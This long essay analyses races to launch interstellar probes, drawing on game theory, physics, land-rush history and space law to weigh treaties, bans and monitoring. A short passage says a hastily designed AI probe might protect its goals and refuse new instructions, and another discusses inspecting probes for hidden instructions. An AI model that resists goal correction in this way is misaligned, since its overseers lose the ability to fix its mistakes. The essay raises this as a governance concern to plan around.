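This also makes the race harder to stop. Carlsmith distinguishes between competition that leaves everyone worse off and competition that favours some values over others. If everyone is worse off, they all have a reason to agree to slow down. But if Red and Blue agreed to launch perfect probes together, each would get 0.50, which is less than Red would get without the agreement.

In principle, Blue could copy Red by launching just as early and deciding later what to do with its territory, but only if it can change its probes' goals after they have left. Carlsmith discusses what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with good values are at no disadvantage because they can use the same strategies as everyone else.

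### Sending the instructions later

The main reply to the worry about hasty goals is that probes could receive instructions after launch. The probes in MacAskill's Forethought essay build radio telescopes to receive them, and distance would often give their owners plenty of time to think. If a probe left for the Andromeda galaxy at 99% of the speed of light, a message sent 25,000 years later would still arrive before it. If the probe were going to a star ten light-years away at the same speed, the message would have to leave within about five weeks to get there first, but a probe that arrived before the message could claim the system and wait.

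Sandberg notes that most of the value of the universe's resources may come from using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. A probe that began using its claimed resources before its final instructions arrived might therefore waste almost all of their value.

Suppose an actor can repair a fraction *u* of a probe's shortfall after launch. Quality *q* then becomes

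*q* + *u*(1 − *q*).

If *u* is 0.05 and the first-mover share is 0.9, the preemption date comes when

0.9 × [*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)] = 0.1.

The solution is a quality of 6%, which the design reaches after seven weeks instead of the 12 it would take without repair. Each side still gets 0.10, and the loss is still 80%. Being able to repair a probe makes an early launch more attractive, so both sides launch earlier, until the lower probe quality cancels the benefit of the repairs.

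If *u* is 0.5, leading is worth at least 0.45 even on the first day, while following is worth 0.10. Both sides therefore launch that day, divide the territory equally and get 0.25 each. Together they keep half the prize because neither can preempt the other by launching earlier.

| Fraction repaired, *u* | First launch, *s* = 0.9 | Prize lost | First launch, *s* = 0.6 | Prize lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
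| 0 | 12 weeks | 80% | 2.2 years | 20% |
| 0.05 | 7 weeks | 80% | 2.1 years | 20% |
| 0.5 | At once | 50% | 10 months | 20% |
| 0.9 | At once | 10% | At once | 10% |

Repair reduces the loss only if *u*, the fraction of the shortfall that an actor can repair, is greater than 2(1 − *s*), the total that the two sides would keep without repair. This threshold is 0.2 in a fierce race, where the first mover's share *s* is 0.9, and 0.8 in a mild race, where *s* is 0.6. Later instructions therefore have the best chance of helping when the race is fierce.

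The formula also assumes that *u* is the same for every launch date. This favors the earliest probes too much, since a message can't help a probe that breaks up on the way. In practice, "at once" would mean as soon as a probe could reach its target, build a receiver and follow new instructions.

Even perfect instructions might give a small *u*, because they would mainly correct the probe's goals. If speed, survival, building and goals are each at 70%, perfecting the goals raises the probe's quality from 24% to 34%. The resulting *u* of 0.14 is too small to reduce the loss, even when the first-mover share is 0.9. If the other three parts are at 90% and the goals are at 30%, perfecting the goals gives a *u* of 0.65. The reply is therefore strongest if the reflection argument is right that goals will lag far behind engineering.

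The probe also has to accept the new goals. MacAskill warns that some preferences are self-protecting. For example, a person who wants to obey a religious teacher might also want to keep that preference, and so have no wish to change. A hastily designed AI could have the same fault. MacAskill suggests that a government whose laws were enforced by AI could store copies of the original system and consult them to check whether later versions had kept its goals. A probe could carry such a copy to detect errors in its descendants, but the copy would also contain any mistakes in the original.

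Rivals could exploit a probe that accepts new goals too easily. If Red can steal Blue's codes or capture its transmitter, Red can take over Blue's territory without fighting. Blue might respond by permanently locking its probes' goals before launch, which would protect them from Red but also prevent Blue from correcting its own mistakes.

An actor could send each probe a procedure for reflection, so that it worked out its own goals without relying on messages. But MacAskill points out that the values people end up with may depend heavily on their initial beliefs and their first choices about how to change them. A hastily chosen procedure could therefore lead to bad goals too, and probes in different galaxies might reach different conclusions.

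If the probes' instructions will come from home, someone there has to keep reflecting after the race is over. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely to do this well, because nobody could make him listen to opposing arguments. An actor that launched in a hurry because it cared mostly about winning might never send better instructions, even if its probes could receive them.

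## Estimating how much of the prize is spent on winning it

A race can waste resources even if every probe is well designed and leaves on the best date. Suppose Ana and Ben both wait until 1 September to pick the blackberries, but each pays lookouts all summer to be sure of getting there first. They sell ripe fruit for £100, but they still have to pay the lookouts. Rivals in space could spend resources in the same way on faster probes, more probes or armed escorts.

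This spending is a separate loss from the one caused by launching early, but it can reduce that loss by delaying the launch. With a first-mover share of 0.6, two equal rivals lose 20% of the prize because the leader's probes are poor. If the leader must also spend a tenth of the prize to go first, leading becomes less attractive, and the first launch moves from year 2.2 to year 3.6. The total loss is still 20%, now split equally between spending and poor probe quality. If each rival must spend a tenth of the prize whoever goes first, the launch stays at year 2.2 and the total loss rises to 40%. Estimating the two losses separately and adding them may therefore count some of the damage twice.

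### When competition consumes the whole prize

A common rule of thumb in economics is that people competing for a prize will together spend as much as it is worth. *Understanding Rent Dissipation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1987) uses this kind of spending to show what game theory can contribute to the study of industries. In game-theoretic models, how much competitors spend depends on the rules and on how evenly matched they are.

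Suppose that whoever spends more on lookouts gets the whole blackberry patch, and the loser gets no money back. If the patch is worth £100 to both Ana and Ben, neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other could spend a pound more and win. Each therefore spends a random amount between nothing and £100. On average each spends £50, so together they spend the full value of the patch. If the patch is worth only £50 to Ben, he often spends nothing, which lets Ana spend less too, and their average total falls to £37.50.

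Luck also reduces spending, because an extra pound then improves the odds but does not guarantee a win. A consolation prize for the loser reduces spending too. If the neighbours paid the money to the village that owns the land, none of it would be wasted, because the village could use it.

Earlier models suggested that firms competing in research spend too much on it. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, shows that this result depends critically on the assumption that the winner takes everything. Without that assumption, firms still generally fail to choose the best level of effort, but the reason depends on how well patents protect the winner. A probe's permanent claim to a star works like a perfect patent, the condition under which overspending is most likely.

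### A contest for the next galaxy

A contest is a game in which players spend resources, and each one's share of the prize depends on its share of the spending. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, an online discussion of whether people with good values can simply copy their rivals' strategies, includes a small model of this kind. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn an amount *c* of what it owns on the effort to colonize, and player A ends with

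(0.5 − *c*<sub>A</sub>) + *c*<sub>A</sub>/(*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>).

The first part is what A keeps of the old galaxy, and the second is its share of the new one.

If each player burns 0.1, they split the new galaxy and end with 0.90 each. But if A burns 0.2 instead, A wins two-thirds of the new galaxy and ends with 0.97. B has the same incentive to burn more. Spending rises until burning a little more would win only as much as is burned, which happens when each player burns 0.25. Each then ends with 0.75, although they could have had 1 each by splitting the new galaxy and burning nothing. Together they have burned a quarter of all the value in the model, or half the value of the new galaxy.

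The same calculation works for *n* equal players. Each one gains from extra spending until

*c* = (*n* − 1)/*n*²,

so their total spending is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the contested prize.

| Number of players | Total spending, as a share of the contested galaxy | Share of both galaxies burned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% |

With ten players, each burns 9% of a galaxy to win 10% of one.

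These figures depend on how strongly spending affects the outcome, which the model assumes. A more general version raises each player's spending to a power *r*, so A's share becomes *c*<sub>A</sub><sup>*r*</sup>/(*c*<sub>A</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + *c*<sub>B</sub><sup>*r*</sup>). Two equal players then use up a fraction *r*/2 of the contested galaxy between them.

| Power, *r* | Share won by spending twice as much as the rival | Total spending, as a share of the contested galaxy |
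|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 (the original model) | 67% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.5% |

Nobody has measured *r* for probes. If doubling the effort barely changes who gets the stars, hardly anything burns.

The model also assumes that the new territory is the same size as the old. If the two players fought over ten galaxies instead of one, they would want to use far more than they have, so they would burn everything they own, but that is only one galaxy out of 11, or 9% of the total. The burned share is highest, at a third, when the new territory is twice the size of the old. Rivals who start from one solar system and race for a galaxy of 100 billion stars could burn everything they owned and lose only one part in 100 billion of the prize. The loss would be large only if the winners kept burning newly claimed stars to win the next ones.

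The discussion also briefly mentions that black holes might make the value an owner could get from resources grow faster than their mass. If value grew with the square of mass, for example, splitting a galaxy between two owners who couldn't pool their halves would lose half its value, even if neither spent anything on the contest. Each would also have more to gain from taking the other's half, so they would probably spend more on the contest.

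### What extra speed buys

Ryan Greenblatt, a participant in the discussion, doubted that a race would use up many resources, though he was not very confident. He thought an actor could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so spending more would not win more. The reply was that a faster probe needs disproportionately more energy, so an actor trying to outpace its rival would use more and more. Both are right about the direction of the effect, so it helps to estimate its size.

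A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)*mc*², where *m* is its mass, *v* is its speed, *c* is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) is the Lorentz factor. The figures in the table don't account for cosmic expansion or braking.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of the probe's mass-energy | Arrival behind a light signal after a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
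| 90% | 1.3 | 111 million years |
| 99% | 6.1 | 10 million years |
| 99.9% | 21 | 1 million years |
| 99.99% | 70 | 100,000 years |

Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves about nine million years on a journey of a billion years. The next step, to 99.99%, takes another 3.3 times the energy and saves 900,000 years. For an actor without a rival, the first step would increase the volume it could reach by less than 3%, and the second by less than 0.3%.

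An actor with a fixed budget also has to give up probes to gain speed. Sandberg works this out for a civilization that can turn matter completely into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of its material into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed is *c*√(1 − *f*²). At 99% of light speed, 14% of the material can become probes, and at 99.9% only 4.5% can, so the faster fleet has about a third as many probes.

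Braking greatly increases the extra energy needed to travel faster. With a perfect rocket for braking, each kilogram delivered at 99% of light speed requires a launch mass of at least 14 kilograms, and at 99.9% at least 45. Because each kilogram launched also needs more energy at the higher speed, the faster launch takes about 11 times as much energy in total. With the fusion rocket in Sandberg's calculations, it would take about 57,000 times as much. A probe can avoid most of this increase if it brakes against the thin gas between the stars with a magnetic sail, or if it travels so far that cosmic expansion slows it down.

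Dust further increases the energy needed to launch a faster probe. Sandberg assumes that a probe can survive an impact only if the energy released is less than the energy that holds the probe together. For a probe as strong as diamond that hits a 2.5-microgram grain, his formula requires a mass of at least 21 kilograms at 99% of light speed and 73 kilograms at 99.9%. The faster probe has to be 3.5 times heavier and needs 3.5 times the energy per kilogram, so launching it takes 12 times as much energy. A rich actor can still reach higher speeds by adding mass, and better shielding might reduce the mass required.

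Radiation is harder to overcome. At these speeds the gas between the stars hits the front of the probe like a beam from a particle accelerator. At 87% of light speed the gas delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, over 30 times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth. By the same formula it delivers about 1.2 megawatts per square metre at 99% and 13 megawatts at 99.9%. At its top speed of about 99.995%, Sandberg's needle-shaped probe would have a kinetic energy 95 times its mass-energy. Unless someone can deflect the gas or build probes from something tougher than ordinary molecules, spending on speed has to stop somewhere near that point.

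That maximum is small compared with a star. Launching a 500-ton replicator at the needle's top speed, with enough fuel for a perfect rocket to stop it, would take about two seconds of the Sun's output. An actor would have to launch about two billion billion of them to use up 1% of the Sun's mass. I think this is the best reason to believe that speed alone can't use up much of the universe.

### A race for microseconds

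Diminishing returns don't necessarily stop actors from investing in speed. An actor that arrives a day before its rival gets the star, even if the journey took a billion years. Stock traders, for example, still compete on speed though they are already close to physical limits.

When news changes what a share is worth, traders race to trade at the old price while it is still available. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading records show only the winner of a race, but these messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel an order, so they show the losers as well.

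Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth about half of the smallest step by which the price could change. But races were so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimated they were worth around $5 billion a year in the world's share markets, and that eliminating them would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

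The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount firms spend on cables, radio towers and engineers, so the study doesn't measure what fraction of the prize they spend. It does show that a tiny advantage can still be worth paying for when the reward goes to whoever is first. A trading firm can spread the cost of one fast connection over millions of races, while an actor that wants to reach a star faster has to spend more resources accelerating each probe.

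### Sending more ships

If both sides' probes travel at the top speed, either side could still try to win by sending more of them. The writer who proposed the two-galaxy model made this point in reply to the argument about speed, and added that rivals could also send warships and escorts. This is a better argument for large waste than the one about speed, because physics sets no comparable limit on how many craft a side can send.

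Sandberg allows that very large numbers of probes could consume any amount of resources, but thinks sending them makes sense in only two situations. One is a journey so dangerous that nearly all the probes are lost on the way. The other is the lottery between rivals who have both reached top speed. If arrival times vary at random and every ship has the same chance of being first, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the ships sent, which is the contest model with *r* equal to 1. If the first launcher has a secure lead, extra ships make almost no difference, and *r* is close to zero.

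How much a side could send is easier to estimate. Sandberg calculates that at γ = 3.7, about 96% of light speed, a side using the mass of one solar system could send 5.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> kilograms of probes, more than the mass of Saturn's moon Mimas, to each of ten billion stars. For all 10<sup>22</sup> stars in the reachable universe, the same formula gives about 54,000 tonnes each, or more than a hundred 500-ton replicators. A side could therefore send many ships to every target while using up only its home system.

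Whether an expanding civilization would use up the systems it captures to launch more probes depends partly on time. A ship has to slow down, build an industry and collect energy before it can launch anything, and meanwhile the front of the expansion moves on. Most of the material lies between the starting point and the farthest galaxies, so by the time a colony there could contribute, the contest at the edge might be nearly over. But probes may be unable to cross the universe in one flight. If they can compete only over shorter distances, every new colony has unclaimed targets within range and a reason to spend its newly captured resources on reaching them.

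Spending may also continue after a claim. Holding a star probably requires far fewer resources than taking one, but the most efficient structures for using its energy might be large and slow to move, which would make them easy to hit. An owner who feared attack might build something smaller and less productive. Even without an attack, this would waste part of the star's value for as long as the threat lasted.

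### What Hanson's frontier burns

Hanson gives the best-known argument that uncoordinated settlement would be wasteful. In his model, a seed lands at an oasis, such as a star, and grows a colony. The colony turns its resources into new seeds and launches them at other oases. Some seeds die on the way, and the first seed to reach an empty oasis gets it. Colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to build, how fast and far to send them, and how much to spend protecting them.

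Suppose each colony at the front launches a thousand seeds and ten survive, so the colonists' numbers grow tenfold each generation. A lineage that launched sooner or flew farther could pull ahead of the rest, though fewer of its seeds would survive. Lineages can keep trading growth for speed as long as more than one seed per colony survives. In the long run, the front therefore consists of colonists who have traded away all their growth, and on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another.

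Tough seeds are extremely valuable under these conditions. If the risk of destruction is constant along the route, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that can travel twice as far, or a thousand that can travel four times as far. Colonists would devote many resources to shielding. They would also leave an oasis only once its growth was slowing, and those who fell behind would hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting.

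Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His model predicts large quantities of unused resources, although the title of his paper suggests that nearly everything burns. He was partly trying to explain how colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy and left so much starlight and gas behind.

Hanson derives how long colonists stay, how fast they travel and how their behaviour changes as the territory fills up, but he never calculates what fraction of the value they destroy. His model counts only resources that a colony can use before its seeds leave, and his equations fit whether those are a tiny share of a star's resources or all of them. If colonists spend a thousand years at a star like the Sun and use all the light it gives off in that time, they use about one ten-millionth of its lifetime output.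 If they can quickly convert the star's whole mass into energy, they might use up the whole star.

In his later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson is more explicit about when the model applies. He assumes that no seed can quickly and reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage, so the fastest way to go a long distance is to stop often. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, by contrast, go straight to their target galaxy and settle it in two or three generations, which leaves little time for competition to select for the most wasteful colonists.

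### How the number of stops changes the loss

The share of resources lost depends strongly on the number of stops. Suppose the targets fill a sphere evenly and settlers cross it in *N* equal hops, using up everything they own at each stop to reach the next. Only the outermost layer survives, so the share lost is (1 − 1/*N*)³.

| Hops from the centre to the edge | Share of the territory burned |
|---|---|
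| 1 | almost none |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 100 | 97% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that colonists can burn a whole star before moving on and that they gain by doing so. If they use only a thousand years of starlight at each stop, even a hundred hops would use about a ten-millionth of the light.

Within a galaxy, one or two hops would probably be enough, and would also be more efficient than many short ones. It is less certain that so few would be enough between galaxies. Ord's figures imply that galaxies in the reachable universe are about ten million light-years apart on average. If probes could compete only over ten times that distance, settlers would need almost 170 hops to reach the edge, and the upper limit on the loss would be 98%.

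Estimates of how likely such waste is are personal judgements. One participant in the discussion had thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated approach would squander most of the galaxy's resources. After some thought, he lowered his credence to about 30%, because high speeds take a lot of resources, a star is hard to use up quickly and few hops are needed. He thought a contest to outnumber rivals at each new system might still be wasteful, and he saw no strong argument either way.

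Sandberg likewise concludes that his calculations don't support the view that large-scale settlement will waste significant resources. Even if probes could reach a γ of 100 million, where collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang begin to create new particles, the region supplying their energy would need a radius only 464 times as large as for a γ of 2. Its volume would be 100 million times as large, so if the slower launch used up one solar system, the faster one would use up only about a thousandth of the Milky Way. He adds that settlement could still lead to major waste if colonists leave without good ground rules, since nobody could enforce coordination over such distances later.

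I find the case for small losses convincing for a race within one galaxy, but less so for galaxies far apart, because nobody knows how far a probe can fly without stopping or how quickly a colony could consume a star.

Colonists who want to use the stars for something worthwhile might also fear losing them to others who care only about expanding. They can avoid losing much ground by travelling almost as fast and waiting until the race is over to use what they have won. Their probes would carry extra instructions, but these might add only a billionth to the data any such probe needs. If the added weight slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, which is less than the effect of random differences in the route.

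This equality affects who gets the stars more than how many stars survive, since patient colonists would have to race as wastefully as everyone else at first. But as the last reachable galaxies fill up, burning a star to gain a little speed wins less and less, so colonists who wanted to use the stars would stop burning them well before the end.

The colonists left behind can also help. Hanson points out that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to people who remain at oases far behind the front. These settlers could repel later invaders and repopulate the abandoned systems around them. Competition selects only weakly against leaving them behind. What they could build would depend on how much of each star the race had left unburned.

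## Choosing rules that remove the reason to launch early

Red and Blue launch bad probes because whoever goes first gets more of the stars. A rule can weaken that reason by lowering the first-mover share, *s*, by shortening the reaction lag so that a rival can respond before the first launcher gains much, or by making it less rewarding to launch alone.

Suppose the first-mover share is 0.9. If the two sides make an enforceable agreement that whoever launches first may send probes to at most 60% of the stars, that share falls to 0.6.

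| | No agreement, *s* = 0.9 | Agreement, *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First launch | 0.24 years | 2.2 years |
| Probe quality at first launch | 11% | 67% |
| Each side's payoff | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prize lost | 80% | 20% |

The agreement delays the first launch by only about two years but quadruples what each side gets. The loss is 2*s* − 1, so lowering the first-mover share by one percentage point saves two percentage points of the prize, and even a weak agreement is worth having. The limit has to apply to where the probes go, because if the leader could claim 90% of the stars and hand over a third of them later, the follower would receive territory that bad probes had already settled.

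### The economics of first possession

Under the rule lawyers call "first possession", the first occupier becomes the owner. *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (Haddock, 1986) uses the example of a farm to show that Barzel's 1968 argument about premature innovation applies to this rule with little change. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the east. On an empty western plot they would earn 200 in a certain year and 10 more each year after that. The farmer should move when the western return catches up with the eastern one.

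But whoever owns the plot by then will enjoy a growing surplus, so somebody will accept a small loss to arrive a year early, and somebody else a larger loss to arrive two years early. At a discount rate of 10%, someone settles the plot ten years too soon, when the early losses exactly cancel the later surplus. The race therefore destroys the whole surplus, which was worth 1,100, or five and a half years of eastern income, at the date when farming should have begun. The launch model gives the same result when the first-mover share is 1, which matches the farming case because a farmer who arrives second gets nothing.

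*Original Assignment of Private Property*, an encyclopedia chapter on law and economics, lists Barzel's paper and Anderson and Hill's *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) among many studies that criticize first possession as inefficient.

Haddock defends first possession only for things that nobody has yet imagined, because nobody can auction or allot them in advance and inventors may need the reward of owning what they find. Even then, he thinks the ownership should expire, as a patent does. This defence doesn't cover stars, which astronomers can list long before anyone reaches them. Haddock considers first possession particularly wasteful for assets that people can define in advance, such as the floor of the North Sea and the surface of the Moon.

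Ownership that expires would also reduce the waste on the farm. If the title lapsed after four years of surplus, a farmer would gain by arriving three years early but not by arriving ten years early. Applying this rule to a star would require somebody to take the territory back from an owner who had spent the whole period building defences.

Haddock would prefer that the government claim all the land and then sell it. He adds in a footnote that this encourages rival governments to compete for title to the land. If Red and Blue are governments, his remedy for the farmers does nothing to stop Red and Blue from racing each other.

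### What land races cost

At noon on 22 April 1889, a gunshot opened part of what is now Oklahoma to settlers, who raced to claim free plots. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, studied more than 73,000 claims from five such rushes and a lottery. Settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper, which implies that spending on speed used up some of the land's value. Bohanon and Coelho (1998), in *The Costs of Free Land*, conclude that participants lost some, if not all, of their gains to this spending, and that the rushes and the lottery had different costs.

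Land records show that the races for land drew far fewer people than newspapers reported, and at one opening the settlers left about four-fifths of the land unclaimed. The waste from racing was probably concentrated on the best plots, as it might be on the nearest stars in a launch race.

The government had fixed the starting time, so settlers could not legally gain by arriving early and competed on speed instead. Some cheated by sneaking in the night before and hiding in the grass. A treaty that set a date for the first interstellar launch would face both problems.

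By 1901 the Secretary of the Interior, Ethan Allen Hitchcock, wanted to improve on what he called "the old method of wild scramble", according to HistoryNet, and that year's land opening used a lottery. A lottery could help Red and Blue too. Suppose the winner of a coin toss may go first whenever its probes are ready, and takes 90% of the stars. The winner gets 0.90 and the loser gets 0.10, which is no less than the loser would get in the race. Before the toss, each expects 0.50. But once the loser's probes pass 11% of full quality, it would do better by ignoring the result and launching first.

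Many more settlers got land under the Homestead Act of 1862, which eventually gave about 10% of the land in the United States to 1.6 million people. A settler had to live on the plot and farm it for five years. Mattheis and Raz (2019), in *There's No Such Thing As Free Land*, measured the long-run effect along the former boundary of Osage tribal land in Kansas. Settlers could homestead on one side but had to buy plots of the same size on the other. In 1990, house values and rents were about half a standard deviation lower on the homesteading side. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of homesteaded land lowered income per person in 2000 by about 0.18 standard deviations near the boundary and by 0.13 in a wider comparison of counties.

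Mattheis and Raz attribute this to the five-year condition rather than to racing. The condition favoured people who were especially good at farming, and they and their descendants were slower to move into other work when industry arrived. The study compares places with each other, so it doesn't show the Act's effect on the country as a whole. Allen and Leonard's *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* also found that homesteading had a negative effect on modern land use, compared with government land sales for cash.

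A government may sometimes want an early rush. Allen and Leonard, in *Why the Rush?*, argue that homesteading brought millions of people into specific areas and so established American sovereignty without military force. In *Late Homesteading* (2024), they study how the same strategy dispossessed Native Americans. A state that feared losing nearby stars to a rival might subsidize early launches for the same reason, even if its own economists told it the probes were poor.

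### The queue for orbits

Governments already register claims to satellite orbits and radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates them. An earlier filing generally has priority over a later one. Filing is cheap compared with building satellites, so operators have an incentive to ask for more than they need. Rwanda filed for over 300,000 satellites in 2021, and Chinese organizations filed for about 200,000 in December 2025.

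Deadlines are meant to discourage empty claims. An operator has seven years from its filing to start using the frequencies. Under rules that governments agreed in 2019, operators of large constellations in low orbits must then deploy 10% of their satellites within two years of that deadline, half within five and all within seven. An operator that falls behind has to shrink its claim.

With a similar register for stars, competitors would race to file claims instead of launching probes. That would be a large improvement, since filing early does much less harm than launching early, but the first to file might claim almost everything. A deadline for launching would bring back some of the pressure to hurry, much as the Homestead Act required settlers to farm at once. With the usual rate of improvement in the launch example, *k* = 0.5, a probe that had to leave within seven years would reach 97%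 of full quality. If designs improved a tenth as fast, it would reach only 30%.

### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

The main international agreement is the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967. It forbids countries from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. A country would therefore not gain legal title to a planet around another star by landing a probe on it. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

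The treaty doesn't forbid sending the probe or set an order or quota for launches. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that the treaty also leaves unclear how far private companies may go in using space resources. Countries have begun to fill the gap themselves. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, the United States passed a law in 2015 that recognizes private property rights in space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have laws to attract space mining companies. The 1979 Moon Agreement set stricter rules on natural resources, but the biggest space powers didn't join. More than 40 countries have since signed the American-led Artemis Accords, while China and Russia have a rival framework for the Moon.

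The ban on appropriation does little to lower the first-mover share. If star systems are easier to defend than to capture, an actor can keep one without legal title, as long as nobody can force it out. Any party can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, although the notice would warn its rivals.

### Dividing the stars before anyone launches

If both sides respect a division of the stars made in advance, neither has a reason to hurry. An 80/20 split would protect probe quality as well as an even one, because in both cases the launch date no longer affects how much territory each side gets.

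The shares do affect who will sign. In the earlier example where Blue was three years behind and the first-mover share was 0.9, the race gave Red 0.72 and Blue 0.10. Red would reject an equal division but might accept any share above 0.72, and Blue would gain from any share above 0.10. If they negotiate before either knows who will be ahead, each has an even chance of either position and expects 0.41 from a race, so both prefer an equal division.

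MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think the United States and China could agree now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of later power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. If they wait until one side has won, the winner no longer has a reason to share. Their argument assumes that each further gain matters less to the winner than the one before. The launch example doesn't need this assumption, because the race destroys part of what the sides are competing for.

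An auction would be more flexible than a fixed allocation. In Haddock's farm example, a bidder who knows that a plot is unusually good can outbid the others and start farming at the right time. Under first possession, the same person has to rush there before anyone else realizes. Somebody else also receives the payment, so it isn't wasted. But an auction needs a seller whose title bidders accept, and nobody owns the stars. If an international body sold them, Red and Blue might compete to control that body instead. An auction would also favour whoever was already rich, so an actor that had won the solar system could probably buy most of what lay beyond it.

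### Banning launches for a time

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that international agreements should permit missions beyond the solar system only with a high degree of international consensus. This would give people time to work out how to govern settlement, with the help of advanced AI, before it begins. Forethought suggests that any new space law or treaty make such travel, or claims to resources outside the solar system, conditional on international agreement. An alternative clause would allow only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. That exception looks dangerous for self-replicating probes, because a probe that can build a telescope from an asteroid may also be able to build a colony.

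Such a ban does little harm if the years before launch are safe. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and settlement would end that risk, a 20-year ban adds about a 2% chance of catastrophe.

Forethought and 80,000 Hours both see a chance to agree on rules like this early. Forethought thinks the clause might meet little resistance, because the relevant governments seem to regard rapid space expansion as very unlikely within 10 to 30 years. 80,000 Hours suggests that countries care so little about distant gains that they might vote generously to show goodwill. Both arguments give more reason to expect governments to sign than to comply later, since a government that gave something away because it seemed worthless may want it back once it becomes valuable.

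The ban works in the model by lowering the payoff to launching alone. If both sides wait for good probes and launch together, each gets 0.5 of the prize. An actor that breaks the ban just before that gets almost *s*, so the penalty must be worth at least *s* − 0.5 of the prize. That is 10% of the prize when *s* is 0.6 and 40% when *s* is 0.9. Trade sanctions might deter a government that cares mostly about life on Earth, but no ordinary sanction is worth 40% of the reachable universe to an actor that values every galaxy equally. A ban is therefore much more credible alongside a rule that lowers the first-mover share.

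Forethought recommends explicitly temporary commitments where people don't yet know the right answer, and gives the use of space resources as an example. It cites as a precedent Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began with interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started after five years. Knowing that the first terms would expire helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

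If a launch ban expires on a known date, both sides may launch that day. How much this matters depends on how good the probes are by then. The table assumes that the first-mover share is 0.9 and that both sides obey the ban and launch together when it ends.

| Length of ban | Prize lost, *k* = 0.5 | Prize lost if designs improve ten times more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 78% |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 61% |
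| 20 years | less than 0.01% | 37% |
| 50 years | almost nothing | 8% |

A ten-year ban could therefore save nearly everything or less than half, depending on the pace of research. A ban that ended when designs passed an agreed test would remove the need to guess that pace. Forethought's idea that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation, instead of a number of years, would partly solve this problem, but computation is only a rough guide to how much designers have learned.

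### Watching the launchers

Inspectors at every launch site could help each side react to the other's launch sooner, and a treaty could give each side the right to respond immediately by launching its own probes. If that response eliminates the whole head start, neither side gains by launching first, and both can wait for a late joint launch.

The follower's reply must cancel the first launcher's entire advantage, however. If the first launcher would keep 51% of the stars after an immediate reply, competition to go first would push the launch back to the first day any probe works, as in the earlier case of a follower that had to respond at once. If a treaty instead reserved 49% of the stars for the follower to claim whenever it was ready, the loss would be only 2%. A right to reply late is therefore much safer than a right to reply fast, unless the fast reply is certain to be fast enough.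 A treaty could add a margin by letting the follower take slightly more than half.

Both sides would also have to keep probes ready to launch, so a false alarm could start the race the rule was meant to prevent. If false alarms occur once every 20 years on average and each makes both sides launch whatever they have, the expected loss is about 9% of the prize.

Secret launches are another weakness. Suppose an undetected launch wins 90% of the stars. If a detected launch leads only to an equal division, cheating is always worth trying, because the cheat gets at least half. Monitoring therefore needs a penalty as well. If inspectors would detect 90% of launches, a cheat they catch must lose at least 4.4% of all the stars from its half. If they would detect only 50%, it must lose 40%. If they would detect less than about 44%, even taking its whole half is not enough to deter cheating.

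Detecting a launch may become harder as industry grows. A one-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as the world now uses in several hours, or as the Sun emits in about a billionth of a second. An inspector would notice that much energy missing from today's economy far more easily than from the output of a swarm of collectors around the Sun.

Rivals have few ways to punish a launch once the probe has left. They might still overtake a slow probe bound for a remote galaxy, but probably not one bound for a nearby star, so nearby stars most need a treaty's protection before launch.

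One possible answer is to build the agreement into the probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two nations could verifiably constrain their automated militaries to obey a treaty, or appoint third-party "treaty bots" to enforce it. Similarly, Red and Blue could inspect each other's probes before departure to check that they would stay within their allotted territory. The inspection would have to find any hidden instructions, and the constraint would have to survive every generation of copying. Building in the agreement would also conflict with the advice to keep commitments temporary, because nobody could easily recall the probes if the two sides wanted to renegotiate.

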